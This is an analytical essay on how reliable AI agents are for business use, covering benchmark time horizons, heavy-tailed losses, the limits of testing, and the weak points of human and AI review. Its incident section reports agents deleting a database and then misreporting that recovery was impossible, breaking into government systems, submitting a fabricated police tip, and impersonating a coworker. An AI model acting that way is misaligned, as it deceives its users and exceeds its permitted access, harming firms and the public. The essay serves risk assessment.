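*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) gives METR's newest figures. The best public models now have 50% horizons of up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers, and horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months.

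A firm that can accept only one failure in 100 needs to know the 99% horizon, which METR does not publish. Measuring it would take many more tasks, all very short, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result. Extending the curve from 27 hours gives a rough estimate, but one that depends heavily on the curve's assumed shape.

| Assumed curve | 80% horizon | 99% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Constant failure rate | 8.7 hours | 23 minutes |
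| Logistic curve, as METR fits, with a ratio of 0.2 | 5.4 hours | 8 minutes |
| Steadily falling failure rate (a Weibull curve), with a ratio of 0.2 | 5.4 hours | 4 minutes |

So a model that completes half of the tasks that take a person 27 hours may be 99% reliable only on tasks that take a person somewhere between a few minutes and half an hour. The last two curves have the same 50% and 80% horizons but differ by a factor of two at 99%, so the published figures are a poor guide to high reliability.

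Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks were almost equally hard for AI. All three estimates fall between those lengths, so a firm could not make its agent much safer just by choosing shorter jobs within that range.

ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, calculated that a systematic error in the human completion times could move horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The newest figure, 27 hours, could therefore be anywhere from 12 to 62 hours. Even at 62 hours, the most favorable 99% estimate would still be under an hour.

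Real work may also be harder than METR's tasks, which have clear instructions and automatic scoring. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), the writer Ramez Naam compared METR-based projections with data from inside OpenAI and Google. The ratios he reports imply 80% horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. These companies were using agents for AI research, which is harder than most office work, and some of the tasks may have been impossible for anyone. The comparison therefore doesn't apply directly to an accounting firm, but it is a good reason not to plan around the benchmark figure.

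The kind of task probably affects an agent's success at least as much as the task's length. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) summarizes data that OpenAI published in *Research acceleration* (2026). Without help, agents completed 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours. They succeeded on 79% of jobs that involved checking training runs but failed on 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the process of running a trained model.

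An agent may still be reliable at a narrow job. In engineering, reliability usually means the probability that a system works without failure for a given period under given conditions. Rabanser and colleagues point out that AI agents in general have no agreed definition of failure, no fixed mix of tasks and no fixed conditions. But a firm that uses an agent only to match invoices to orders can specify all three, and might find that the agent is 99% reliable on that job whatever its time horizon.

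It would take far more than a handful of trials to show that an agent succeeds at a task 99% of the time. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time has a 53% chance of succeeding in all six of six runs, so GPT-5 may not meet a 99% standard even on the tasks where it succeeded in every run. A 90% success rate may be good enough if a person reviews each result before it takes effect. Without that review, it would mean about 100 uncaught failures in every 1,000 jobs.

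### Whether better models will solve the problem

The Princeton study used only two benchmarks, which cover a small part of what agents do. With only 26 tasks on τ-bench, each task counts for almost 4% of the result. The study also used a single agent design for each benchmark. The software around a model can matter a lot; GPT-6 Astra's scores on ARC-AGI-3 differed by 37 points between two setups. A better design might well make the same models more consistent.

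Temperature, the setting that controls how much randomness a model uses in choosing its words, complicates the comparison over time. Rabanser and colleagues set it to zero where they could, and the remaining variation came from sources such as hardware rounding and server load. They note that agents may need a higher temperature to reach their best accuracy, so the study may overstate how consistent agents would be in practice.

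But reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, don't let users change the temperature, so the researchers ran them at their default settings. If those defaults allow more randomness, the study tested newer models under harder conditions than some of the older ones, which could explain part of the lack of progress in consistency. Still, reasoning models were generally more reliable than comparable models without reasoning, so the effect can't have been overwhelming.

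A more basic objection is that agents will become reliable as models become more capable, since an agent that is always right is also perfectly consistent. Rabanser and colleagues reply that this holds only in the limit of perfect accuracy, and that current agents are far from it. However, their own formula partly supports the objection. At 99% accuracy, no agent can score below 0.96 for consistency, so the difference between erratic and steady agents nearly vanishes well before accuracy is perfect. How much harm the remaining 1% of failures do is a separate question.

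The trend in time horizons also favors the objection. METR expects horizons at higher success rates to grow at a similar pace to the 50% horizon. If they keep doubling every 3.6 months, the 99% horizon would grow from the estimates above to an eight-hour day in roughly 16 to 25 months. That would be a big change for firms, but the projection applies to tasks like METR's. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard the group expects of its employees. The test measured quality rather than repeatability, but it suggests that near-perfect accuracy on ordinary work is still some way off.

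Firms can also cancel out the improvement by giving better agents more demanding work, as in Gans's model. Under Ord's model, a firm that doubles the length of its jobs whenever the horizon doubles will have the same share fail, and each failure will spoil more work.

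## Are AI errors heavy-tailed, and can a firm find out in time?

Nobody has enough data yet to tell whether AI errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that a few very large losses make up much of the total cost. Most firms can't find out by testing, because the most important errors are too rare to show up in any test they could afford. The hypothesis is plausible, since losses from data breaches and natural disasters often follow this pattern. However, the driverless taxi company Waymo, which publishes unusually detailed crash data, has had far fewer severe crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance.

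### A typical loss of 1,900 dollars and an average of 11,000

The Pareto distribution is the simplest example of a heavy tail. It has a minimum loss $m$ and an exponent $\alpha$, and the chance that a loss $X$ exceeds some amount $x$ is

$$P(X > x) = \left(\frac{m}{x}\right)^{\alpha}$$

A smaller exponent makes very large losses more common. Suppose the minimum loss is 1,000 dollars and the exponent is 1.1. Half of all losses are below about 1,900 dollars, but the mean, $\alpha m/(\alpha-1)$, is 11,000 dollars, and only 7% of losses are above it. The worst fraction $p$ of losses makes up a share $p^{\,1-1/\alpha}$ of the total. The worst 1%, those above about 66,000 dollars, therefore account for about two thirds of all the money lost.

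| Exponent | Median loss, in dollars | Mean loss, in dollars | Share of the total from the worst 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1,260 | 1,500 | 5% |
| 2 | 1,410 | 2,000 | 10% |
| 1.5 | 1,590 | 3,000 | 22% |
| 1.1 | 1,880 | 11,000 | 66% |
| 0.7 | 2,690 | infinite | approaches 100% as losses accumulate |

From the top of the table to the bottom, the median roughly doubles, while the mean rises from 1,500 dollars to infinity. A manager who knows what an ordinary AI error costs therefore knows very little about the average cost. A firm can also underestimate the average from its own records. With an exponent of 1.1, a firm that has had 50 losses has a 61% chance of never having had one from the worst 1%. Firms in that position would, on average, estimate the mean loss at about 3,800 dollars, roughly a third of the true figure.

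Losses can have an infinite mean even if every loss is finite. The average of past losses then tends to keep rising as more are recorded, however long the record is. *Building up Cyber Resilience by Better Grasping Cyber Risk* (2022) explains that for tail exponents between 1 and 2, the mean is finite but the variance is infinite. In that case, the standard deviation that separated Firm A from Firm B in the first section would never stabilize if calculated from past losses.

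In practice, something always limits a loss. If no single error can cost more than $C$, the average loss becomes

$$m + \frac{m}{\alpha-1}\left(1-\left(\frac{m}{C}\right)^{\alpha-1}\right)$$

A firm with only a million dollars to lose would itself lose about 6,000 dollars per error on average. The other 5,000 dollars of the average would fall on its clients, its lenders or the public. If the firm could somehow hold every error to 10,000 dollars, the average would drop to about 3,100 dollars, although only 8% of errors would ever reach the limit. So the heaviness of the tail may depend at least as much on what a firm lets its agent do as on the agent itself. (A limit on each transaction would not be enough, because an agent can make the same mistake a hundred times.)

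### Loss data, mostly from other fields

Researchers have fitted Pareto-like tails to losses in several fields. *Infinite-mean models in risk management* (2024) collects tail exponents of 0.6 to 1.5 for earthquakes, about 0.85 for the cost of fighting wildfires in Alberta, and 0.6 to 0.7 for nuclear accidents. Many of these exponents are below 1, which means the fitted distribution has an infinite mean.

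Data breaches are a closer comparison. Maillart and Sornette (2008), in *Heavy-tailed distribution of cyber-risks*, found an exponent of about 0.7 for the number of personal identities lost per event, whatever the type or size of the organization. They attribute this partly to the sizes of organizations, which are also heavy-tailed. The largest possible loss also grows faster than an organization's size, so one ten times as large could lose about 20 times as many identities. An AI agent with access to all of a firm's systems might inherit this pattern, because the things it can damage vary in value in the same way. But this is an analogy, and the breach data are old and measure losses in records instead of dollars.

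No one appears to have published a severity distribution fitted to real losses from AI agents. Xu, Dai and colleagues write in *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026) that closed claim histories for AI agents "do not yet exist", so they simulated a portfolio of losses and used 31 public cases to set the dollar scale. *Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk* (2025) starts from the ordinary delays of a warehouse robot and adds a small chance of an extreme failure drawn from a heavy-tailed distribution. Experts choose how often such failures happen in the model and how heavy the tail is. Such models can help a firm plan, but they are not evidence that real losses are heavy-tailed.

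Even if the 31 public cases were a fair sample of losses, they would be too few to estimate the mean loss reliably. The standard error of an estimated Pareto exponent is roughly $\alpha/\sqrt{n}$ for $n$ losses, so an estimate of 1.1 from 31 losses has a 95% range of about 0.7 to 1.5. The mean loss is infinite at the low end of that range and about 3,000 dollars at the high end. Distinguishing an exponent of 1.1 from 1 would take around 465 losses.

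Public cases are also unlikely to be a fair sample. Journalists prefer dramatic failures, which would make the tail look too heavy, while firms have good reasons to keep quiet about expensive ones. *Bubble, Bubble, AI's Rumble* (2025) describes a search of financial regulators' websites for AI-related incidents since 2010 that found 20 trading errors, none of them in four prominent AI incident databases. The project then generated 2,999 artificial records modeled on those 20. These records may help in designing a database, but they add no information about how large the next real loss might be.

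Another approach is to learn about the largest losses from smaller ones. *Simplifying Cyber Cat(astrophe)s with Cyber Kittens* (2026) tries this for cyberattacks, for which no one has yet published estimates of the tail for the very largest events. It treats losses at single companies and losses across the economy as draws from one power law. This could work for AI if minor and severe errors came from the same process, but that is doubtful. A firm can learn a good deal from thousands of mistaken refunds about how large such a refund can get, but hardly anything about the chance that the same agent will delete the customer database.

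Insurers have started to worry that AI losses may be heavy-tailed. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) warns that losses from AI agents "could become heavy-tailed" if little effort goes into controlling the worst of them. By one estimate it reports, AI incidents roughly doubled each year from 2023 to 2025 while usage grew 4.5-fold a year, so incidents per unit of use fell by about 80% over the period. But the worst incidents seemed to become more severe. In 2022 an Air Canada chatbot invented a refund policy. By 2025 a solar company in Minnesota was suing Google, alleging that false claims in an AI search feature had cost it contracts worth tens of millions of dollars, and families had begun to sue over deaths.

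The lead author works for a company that insures AI, and Trout and colleagues themselves call the incident data too noisy for strong conclusions. The rise in the worst cases is also weaker evidence than it looks, because a growing number of incidents would keep producing new records even if the tail had not changed. If incidents double each year, there are four times as many after two years, and the largest of four times as many draws from the same Pareto distribution (with an exponent of 1.1) is typically about 3.5 times as large. Finally, the sums in lawsuits are what plaintiffs demand, and courts may award much less.

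The court sanctions described earlier may be the closest thing to public loss data on AI errors, and a single case made up most of one quarter's total. But judges choose the amounts, and the amounts exclude most of the harm to clients.

### Alarming incidents that cost little

Some of the best-documented incidents look very serious but seem to have done limited damage. Rabanser and colleagues mention a coding agent from the software company Replit that deleted a live database in July 2025, against its instructions. The user, the software investor Jason Lemkin, got the data back by restoring an earlier version, which the agent had wrongly told him was impossible. Xu and colleagues cite a similar case at the company PocketOS, where the deletion took nine seconds, too little time for any supervisor to step in.

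In June 2026 an OpenAI model broke into an Australian government website that publishes statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance program. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026), it found a way to make the server run instructions sent through the public reporting page, without an account or password. The model reached four government systems in all. OpenAI apologized in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) and said this happened during internal training and evaluation. The model opened files that were not public, but the Medicare site holds only non-sensitive statistics, according to Telecompaper's *Australia launches probe after OpenAI AI agent accessed govt portal*. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said the government did not believe the agent had accessed personal information (SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese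 reveals* (2026)).

A month later, one of Anthropic's smaller commercial models, Claude Haiku 4.5, sent the Philadelphia police a made-up eyewitness account of a real unsolved murder. Anthropic had assigned the model to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). One of those pages was the police department's tip form. Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) reports that the email that should have alerted officers went to a spam folder, so apparently nobody acted on the tip.

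Luck helped limit the harm in these three cases. A backup worked, the server held statistics instead of patients' records, and a spam filter caught the message. The same actions in slightly different surroundings could have destroyed a company or sent detectives after an innocent person, so these cases don't show that severe errors are cheap. But treating every incident as if the worst had happened would exaggerate the danger, since backups and spam filters are common. None of the three has a published dollar cost, so they can't be used to fit a distribution.

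These incidents do show how long a severe error can stay hidden. OpenAI found the Australian breach in mid-August, about two months after it happened, and told the government on 10 September, 84 days after the breach. Anthropic found the false tip in its own logs after 72 days, and the police criticized the delay, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026). An agent that handles 1,000 tasks a day would complete another 72,000 in 72 days. Both companies build AI and keep detailed logs of what their models do, but a firm that only buys access to a model may have far fewer records to search.

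Finding rare incidents in logs can take a very large search. In July 2026, after reviewing more than 141,000 items, Anthropic disclosed that some of its models had broken into real systems during cybersecurity tests (Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026)). The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts* describes a much larger search, which found four models that had access to the open internet by mistake. The test instructions had told the models they were in a simulation without internet access. One of them attacked a real company's website in four runs.

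Four cases in 481 million transcripts, or about one in 120 million, is not a useful error rate because most of those transcripts presumably gave the model no chance to attack anything. The rate must have been far higher among the tests with the faulty setup. All four cases came from tests built by the same outside partner, so they had a common cause, and the models ran without the safeguards in Anthropic's products. A firm would need to know how often such errors happen in work like its own, with the permissions it grants.

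Errors look less severe on benchmarks. When Rabanser and colleagues tested agents on τ-bench's airline customer service tasks, most rule violations were of low to moderate severity, and serious ones were rare. However, the scoring could not have revealed a heavy tail. A low-severity violation counts as 0.25, a medium one as 0.5 and a high one as 1, so exposing one customer's data and exposing a million customers' data could get the same score. The worst possible violation counts only four times as much as the mildest, whereas in the Pareto example a loss at the edge of the worst 1% is 66 times the minimum.

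The number of runs is also small. Each model had five ordinary runs on each of 26 tasks, or 130 in total, so even a model with no serious violations in those runs might have a true rate above 2%.

### What a thousand clean trials allow

That last figure comes from a simple calculation. If severe failures happen independently with probability $p$ per task, the chance of seeing none in $n$ tasks is $(1-p)^n$. The largest rate that a clean record can't rule out with 95% confidence is the one for which

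$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \quad \text{or approximately} \quad p = \frac{3}{n}$$

A thousand trials without a severe failure are still consistent with a severe failure rate of 0.3%, or 300 in 100,000 tasks. The true rate may well be much lower, but a thousand trials are too few to show this.

| Rate to rule out | Failure-free experience needed |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 tasks | about 3,000 tasks |
| 1 in 100,000 tasks | about 300,000 tasks |
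| 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, the American rate in 2013 | 275 million miles |
| 1 catastrophic error per billion flight hours, the aviation target | 3 billion flight hours |

The driving figure comes from *Driving to Safety* (2016), by Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation. They calculated that 100 self-driving cars, running day and night at 25 miles an hour, would need about 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles. That distance is enough only if there are no deaths, and a single death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles.

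Computer scientists Ricky Butler and George Finelli described the same problem in 1993. They argued that testing cannot measure the reliability of life-critical software, because the required failure rates are so low that the tests would take thousands of years. Building several versions of a program and comparing their answers doesn't avoid the problem, because the reliability calculation would have to assume that the versions fail independently, and checking that assumption at such low rates would take just as much testing. This is even harder with AI models, which often give the same wrong answers.

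In the same year, Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini considered what a clean record should lead someone to expect. Suppose a tester starts out regarding every failure rate as equally likely. After $n$ tasks without a failure, the chance that the next $k$ tasks will also be free of failures is about

$$\frac{n}{n+k}$$

After 1,000 clean tasks, the tester should give only even odds that the next 1,000 will also be clean, and a 1% chance that the next 100,000 will be. Someone with good reasons to expect a low failure rate could give much better odds, but most of that confidence would come from those reasons rather than the tests.

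All these calculations assume that the trials resemble real work, which they often don't. Agents in simulated apps did far worse once Lia and Dipta added everyday hazards, as the previous section described. Running ten tasks a hundred times each also gives much weaker evidence than running a thousand different tasks. And if the supplier replaces the model every few months, part of the evidence comes from a model the firm no longer uses.

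An ordinary firm probably won't learn its rate of severe errors before it makes one. Firm B, from the first section, does 1,000 jobs a year and makes a severe error on one job in 1,000. It would need about three years without a severe error to rule out a rate that high, but it has a 95% chance of making at least one in that time, and that error may close the firm.

A hundred such firms could collect the same evidence in about 11 days if they used the same system for similar work and pooled their records. Competition makes this less likely, because each firm would have to tell its rivals about its failures. Trout and colleagues recommend a shared incident database for insurers, but they expect insurers to keep their data private by default, because an insurer profits when it can price risks that its competitors can't.

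Firms can also look for severe errors instead of waiting for them. In red teaming, testers try to cause such errors. This can quickly reveal whether an agent is able to delete a database or send money to a stranger. It doesn't show how often the agent would do so in ordinary work, but a firm may not need to know that if it can remove the agent's permission to take those actions.

Experts can sometimes estimate a rare event with little data. Trout and colleagues report that in the early days of nuclear power, insurers put the chance of a serious incident at about one in 400 reactor-years, while a government study put it at one in 20,000. A later review found that the insurers' figure was about the right size. Doubts about testing therefore aren't a reason for firms to give up on estimates. But the two estimates differed by a factor of 50, and it took years of running reactors to show which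 was closer.

### Severe crashes in 271 million driverless miles

Driving is one job where AI has nearly the required amount of real experience. Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by June 2026, almost exactly the distance in Kalra and Paddock's calculation. The company compares its crashes with those expected of human drivers over the same distance in the same areas. The counts below are calculated from the percentages and differences it publishes.

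| Crashes that led to | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | about 1,020 | about 180 | 82% |
| An airbag deployment in any vehicle | about 440 | about 80 | 82% |
| A serious injury or a death | about 58 | about 3 | 95% |

The reduction is largest for the worst crashes. If AI drivers had fewer but worse accidents than people, it would shrink from the top of the table to the bottom. Around 6% of the expected human injury crashes are serious or fatal, compared with under 2% of Waymo's. Waymo had only three such crashes, which could partly be luck, but even if it had had nine, the reduction would still be about 85%.

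These are Waymo's own figures, and they have some weaknesses. The company counts a crash as serious only once it has the police report, so a few may be missing, and its human comparison leaves out freeways. The comparison is also biased against Waymo, because the company must report even the slightest contact to the federal regulator, while people often don't report their crashes and the human figures for serious crashes aren't corrected for this. Waymo publishes the identifiers of its crash reports, so outsiders can check the counts.

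Deaths are still too rare to compare reliably with the human rate. At the 2013 rate, human drivers would have killed about three people over that distance, so even a perfect record would have fallen just short of Kalra and Paddock's standard. Waymo pools deaths with serious injuries, which gives it enough cases to compare, but the combined figure doesn't separate out deaths, the very end of the tail.

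The improvement is also uneven across crash types. Waymo had 96% fewer injury crashes at intersections than expected, but only 48% fewer rear-end injury crashes. In many of the rear-end crashes, a human driver presumably hit the Waymo car from behind, and better driving by Waymo can do less to prevent those.

Waymo's record shows that an AI system can make fewer severe errors than people do, but a language model with access to a firm's accounts may not. Waymo does one narrow job, and someone records nearly every bad outcome. A car crash can also usually injure only a handful of people, while a software agent can damage every record in a database at once. Waymo's losses might still be heavier-tailed than its crashes, because a software fault could affect many cars on the same day and the public may react strongly to a single terrible crash (a later section covers the closure of Waymo's rival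 Cruise).

For most office work, there are also no good figures on how often people make severe errors. In 2017 an engineer at the software company GitLab deleted a live database by mistake, and the company lost about six hours of data. Nobody can tell from that incident and the one at Replit whether engineers or agents are more dangerous, because nobody knows how many such tasks each of them carries out. Anesthesiology is one of the professions with usable figures. According to Trout and colleagues, about one patient in 10,000 died in the 1970s and one in 100,000 by the 1990s, and doctors and insurers had pooled their malpractice claims to learn what was going wrong. A consulting firm that wanted to know whether AI had made its severe errors more common would first have to count how often its consultants gave disastrous advice without it.

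## Can checking remove the severe errors, and who will pay for it?

Checking can remove many severe errors but not all, because people miss plausible mistakes and AI reviewers often make the same mistakes they are supposed to find. Limiting what a system may do can reduce the harm from an error even when nobody notices it. A firm will usually pay for these protections only if it would bear enough of the possible loss itself.

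In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) had an AI model read the records of 95 failed runs by teams of AI agents and judge which of several safeguards could have caught the mistake.

| Safeguard | Failed runs it could have reached |
|---|---|
| A separate AI judge that reads the evidence | 74% |
| Rules about the task, fixed at the start | 67% |
| Checking the agent's beliefs against its surroundings | 43% |
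| Human review | 33% |
| Tests | 21% |

Nobody reran the agents with these safeguards in place, so the figures show what a safeguard might have caught if it had worked well. In 72% of the runs, the record contained evidence of the mistake before the run failed, but in 88% of those runs no agent acted on it. An AI judge would do well only if it used evidence that the agents had not acted on.

### How well people catch plausible errors

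In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 36 people to complete programming tasks with an AI coding agent. In some tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that the available tests did not catch. The researchers had warned everyone that the tests covered only the basics, but participants fixed only 28 of 71 these defects (39%). In 79% of the cases where they missed the defect, they rated their confidence in the finished program at 4 or 5 out of 5.

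A visible failure made people more careful, but apparently not for long. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects when the previous task had visibly failed its tests, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came between the failure and the defect. These numbers are small, though the difference remained after adjusting for task difficulty. If an agent makes one severe error in 10,000 tasks, its reviewers will see thousands of correct results between failures.

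Other research suggests that attention falls as errors become rarer. In *Effects of machine learning errors on human decision-making*, people searched images for target letters with help from a simulated AI system. As the system became more accurate, they became more likely to accept its false alarms. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) adds that inspectors miss rare targets disproportionately often. It cites Bastani and Cachon, who show that the pay needed to keep supervisors vigilant rises as AI becomes more accurate.

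Better AI can reduce the number of errors that get through even if reviewers miss a larger share of them. Suppose the error rate falls from 10 to 1 per 1,000 tasks, and reviewers who used to miss 30% of errors now miss 90%. The errors that get through fall from 3 to 0.9 per 1,000 tasks. But reviewers now catch only 0.1 errors per 1,000 tasks, down from 7, and the firm may be paying them nearly the same wages.

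Experience helps people catch AI errors, but they still miss many. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones.

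One proposed remedy is to have people make their own judgment before they see the AI's answer. *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming* cites preliminary evidence that this reduces overreliance. However, *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in which it did not help. In the trial, 48 physicians and final-year medical students classified heart sounds as normal or abnormal while the AI's accuracy fell in stages from 90% to zero. Their accuracy fell from 81% to 58%, although their unaided judgments did not get worse.

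In the last stage, participants who made their own judgment before seeing the AI's answer scored 52%, while those who saw the AI's answer first scored 65%. Only 12.5% of participants said without prompting that they had noticed the AI's decline. Every recommendation in the last stage was wrong, so anyone who realized this could have scored 100% by reversing them all. Real malfunctions are rarely so complete, but smaller ones would presumably be harder to notice.

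Better tools for reviewers have had mixed results. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), a new display helped people find an agent's errors faster and made them more confident, but did not make them meaningfully more accurate. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), reviewers checked court cases against a list of requirements, and an assistant that cited the relevant evidence raised their accuracy by 5.3 percentage points. Errors on one requirement, about the balance of a debt, fell by 62%. The narrow questions may have helped, since reviewers could check each answer against a document.

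### Tests, citation checkers and proof checkers

Fatigue doesn't affect automatic checks, but they catch only the kinds of errors they were designed to detect. In the programming experiment, code with hidden defects passed the tests because none of the tests covered those defects. Likewise, a citation checker may accept a citation to a real case that doesn't support the argument.

A proof checker is much stricter, because it accepts a mathematical proof only if every step follows from fixed rules, so a well-written but invalid argument fails. Someone still has to confirm that the formal statement expresses the problem they wanted to solve. Most business decisions have no such formal statement. Software could check the arithmetic in the consulting case about the three clothing brands, but the consultants who went wrong had usually missed something in the interviews.

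### A million steps without an error

A firm can remove many random errors by running the same task several times and taking a vote. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, used this method on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes $2^{20} - 1 = 1{,}048{,}575$ moves, so a model that got 99.9% of moves right would make about a thousand mistakes.

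Meyerson and colleagues gave each move to a separate run of a small model, GPT-4.1-mini, along with a strategy and the current position of the disks. They repeated each run until one answer had three more votes than any other. They also discarded very long or badly formatted answers, which tended to come from confused reasoning. The system completed the puzzle without an error.

If the model gives the right answer with probability $p$ and all its wrong answers agree, which is the worst case, the right answer wins by a lead of $k$ votes with probability

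$$\frac{1}{1 + \left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^k}$$

The table assumes that the model is right 99.9% of the time and that its errors are independent.

| Lead required | Chance of an error on one move | Chance of a perfect solution |
|---|---|---|
| 1 vote | 1 in 1,000 | practically nil |
| 2 votes | about 1 in a million | 35% |
| 3 votes | about 1 in a billion | 99.9% |

The puzzle suits this method unusually well. The researchers supplied the plan, so the model only had to carry it out. Each move has a single short answer, which lets a program compare votes exactly, and the current position contains nearly everything the next run needs. The errors were also close to independent. When the researchers ran the model twice on the same 10,000 steps, no step went wrong both times. A few steps were harder for no obvious reason, and one needed 18 rounds of voting. (An ordinary program can solve the puzzle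 too, but the aim was to test whether language models could follow a very long procedure.)

Voting works well for random slips but not for a misunderstanding that the model repeats. When a model is more likely to be wrong than right, voting makes it less accurate. If it gives the right answer 40% of the time and the same wrong answer otherwise, requiring a lead of three votes reduces its success rate to 23%. A vote on the programming task that Claude Opus 4.8 failed five times for the same reason would have unanimously chosen a faulty program.

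### When different models make the same mistake

Using different models should help catch errors that one model repeats, but only if the others don't make them too. Suppose two reviewers each catch 80% of errors. Together they catch 96% if their misses are independent, but still only 80% if they miss the same errors.

The evidence of shared errors is strong, and it goes beyond the 60% agreement on wrong answers that Kim and colleagues measured. More recently, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, gave 15 models 305 multiple-choice questions. On average, the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. (The two percentages may not be directly comparable.)

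A majority vote of the 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5% and at least one model was right on 98.4%. The models' average accuracy was about 75%, and 15 independent voters with that accuracy would have reached a correct majority about 98% of the time. Shared misconceptions don't explain the whole shortfall, because a few questions were flawed or depended on a document that the models had not seen. The vote also lost to the best model partly because it weighted all models equally. *Hidden Clones* (2026) reports a similar pattern for 17 vision models. Voting added only 0.41 percentage points to the best model's 86.29%, although at least one model was right on 95.06% of the questions.

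*Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) shows mathematically why adding more models stops helping. In its analysis, each model has an error rate $e$, and a correlation $\rho$ links the underlying scores that determine whether any two models err. Even with an unlimited number of models, the majority's error rate doesn't fall below

$$\Phi\left(\frac{\Phi^{-1}(e)}{\sqrt{\rho}}\right)$$

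where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. If each model errs 10% of the time and $\rho$ is 0.5, the limit is 3.5%. For very rare errors the formula gives a much lower limit, but this depends on its assumption that the scores follow a bell curve. A blind spot that affects all the models at once might not fit that assumption.

The case for voting is good when errors are less closely related. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) finds that agreement between different models can be a better guide to correct reasoning than a model trained to grade each step, and that the decisive condition is whether the models' errors are independent.

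The ActiveVision test, described earlier, gives little evidence that models' errors are independent. Zhang and colleagues report that the six models' successes overlapped only weakly and that no item was solved by all six. But each model solved only 2% to 11% of the 85 items, so their successes would rarely coincide even if their errors were related. The models had only 30 successes in total, so at least 55 items went unsolved. They also tended to err in the same direction, such as by counting too few objects in crowded pictures. A firm that could recognize a right answer could gain from the scattered successes, but a majority vote would nearly always fail.

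The same problem affects a second model used as a reviewer. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to grade other models, it overstated the accuracy of weaker ones because it accepted mistakes it also made. Buying the reviewer from another company may not help much. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) finds that reviewer models from different companies are about as correlated as those from the same company. The best combination it tested mixed leading commercial models with open-weight models, which anyone can download.

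AI reviewers can still be useful. In *To Err Is Human* (2025), one model found 60% of the mistakes that researchers had planted in scientific papers, and 83% of the problems it flagged in a separate sample were real. Models seem to be worse at noticing omissions. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) tested five kinds of remedy for missed omissions in AI-written clinical notes, including more votes, and none made detection good enough to use. In an earlier study that it cites, physicians caught only a quarter to a third of omissions and a similar share of other errors. A human reviewer may therefore catch some errors that a second model misses, even if neither is very reliable alone.

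### Abstaining and limiting the damage

A system can also pass a task to a person when its confidence is low. This catches only errors made with low confidence, and the Princeton study found that agents' confidence often fails to separate their successes from their failures. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), an AI model was wrong on 76 of its 122 low-confidence items, so it made sense to pass them on. Showing people the model's top two answers raised their accuracy by 17.4 percentage points where the model was right. Where the model was wrong, and a second opinion was most needed, the gain was only 5.3 points and could have been chance.

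A firm can limit irreversible actions by capping payments, delaying deletions or withholding permissions. These limits apply even if nobody recognizes the error and every model would make the same mistake. Wang and colleagues describe an agent in a simulated company that needed to contact a coworker. It changed the name on the account it was using to the coworker's, sent its question to someone else and then waited through 81 turns for a reply. Withholding permission to rename accounts would have prevented the name change, though the agent might still have failed the task.

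Undoing an agent's actions afterward is less dependable. Wang and colleagues judged that restoring the agent to its state before the mistake would have been enough in 35 of the 95 failed runs. In 56 runs the fault was in the plan or instructions, so the agent would have repeated it. Hardly any of these runs changed outside systems, where recovery is harder. A restored agent may repeat a payment that has already gone through, and a filter for duplicates may miss the second request if the agent words it differently.

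These limits also make an agent slower and less useful. They do little about bad advice that a client follows, or about confidential information that has already left the firm.

### A 20-dollar check

Suppose an AI system fails severely once in 10,000 tasks, and each failure costs 1 million dollars. A check costs 20 dollars per task and catches 80% of these failures. On average, it averts

$$0.0001 \times 0.8 \times 1{,}000{,}000 = 80 \text{ dollars per task}$$

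The check is worth its cost. But if the firm bears only 200,000 dollars of each loss, the check reduces the firm's expected losses by only 16 dollars per task, so the firm drops it. Dropping the check saves the firm 4 dollars per task and costs everyone else 64.

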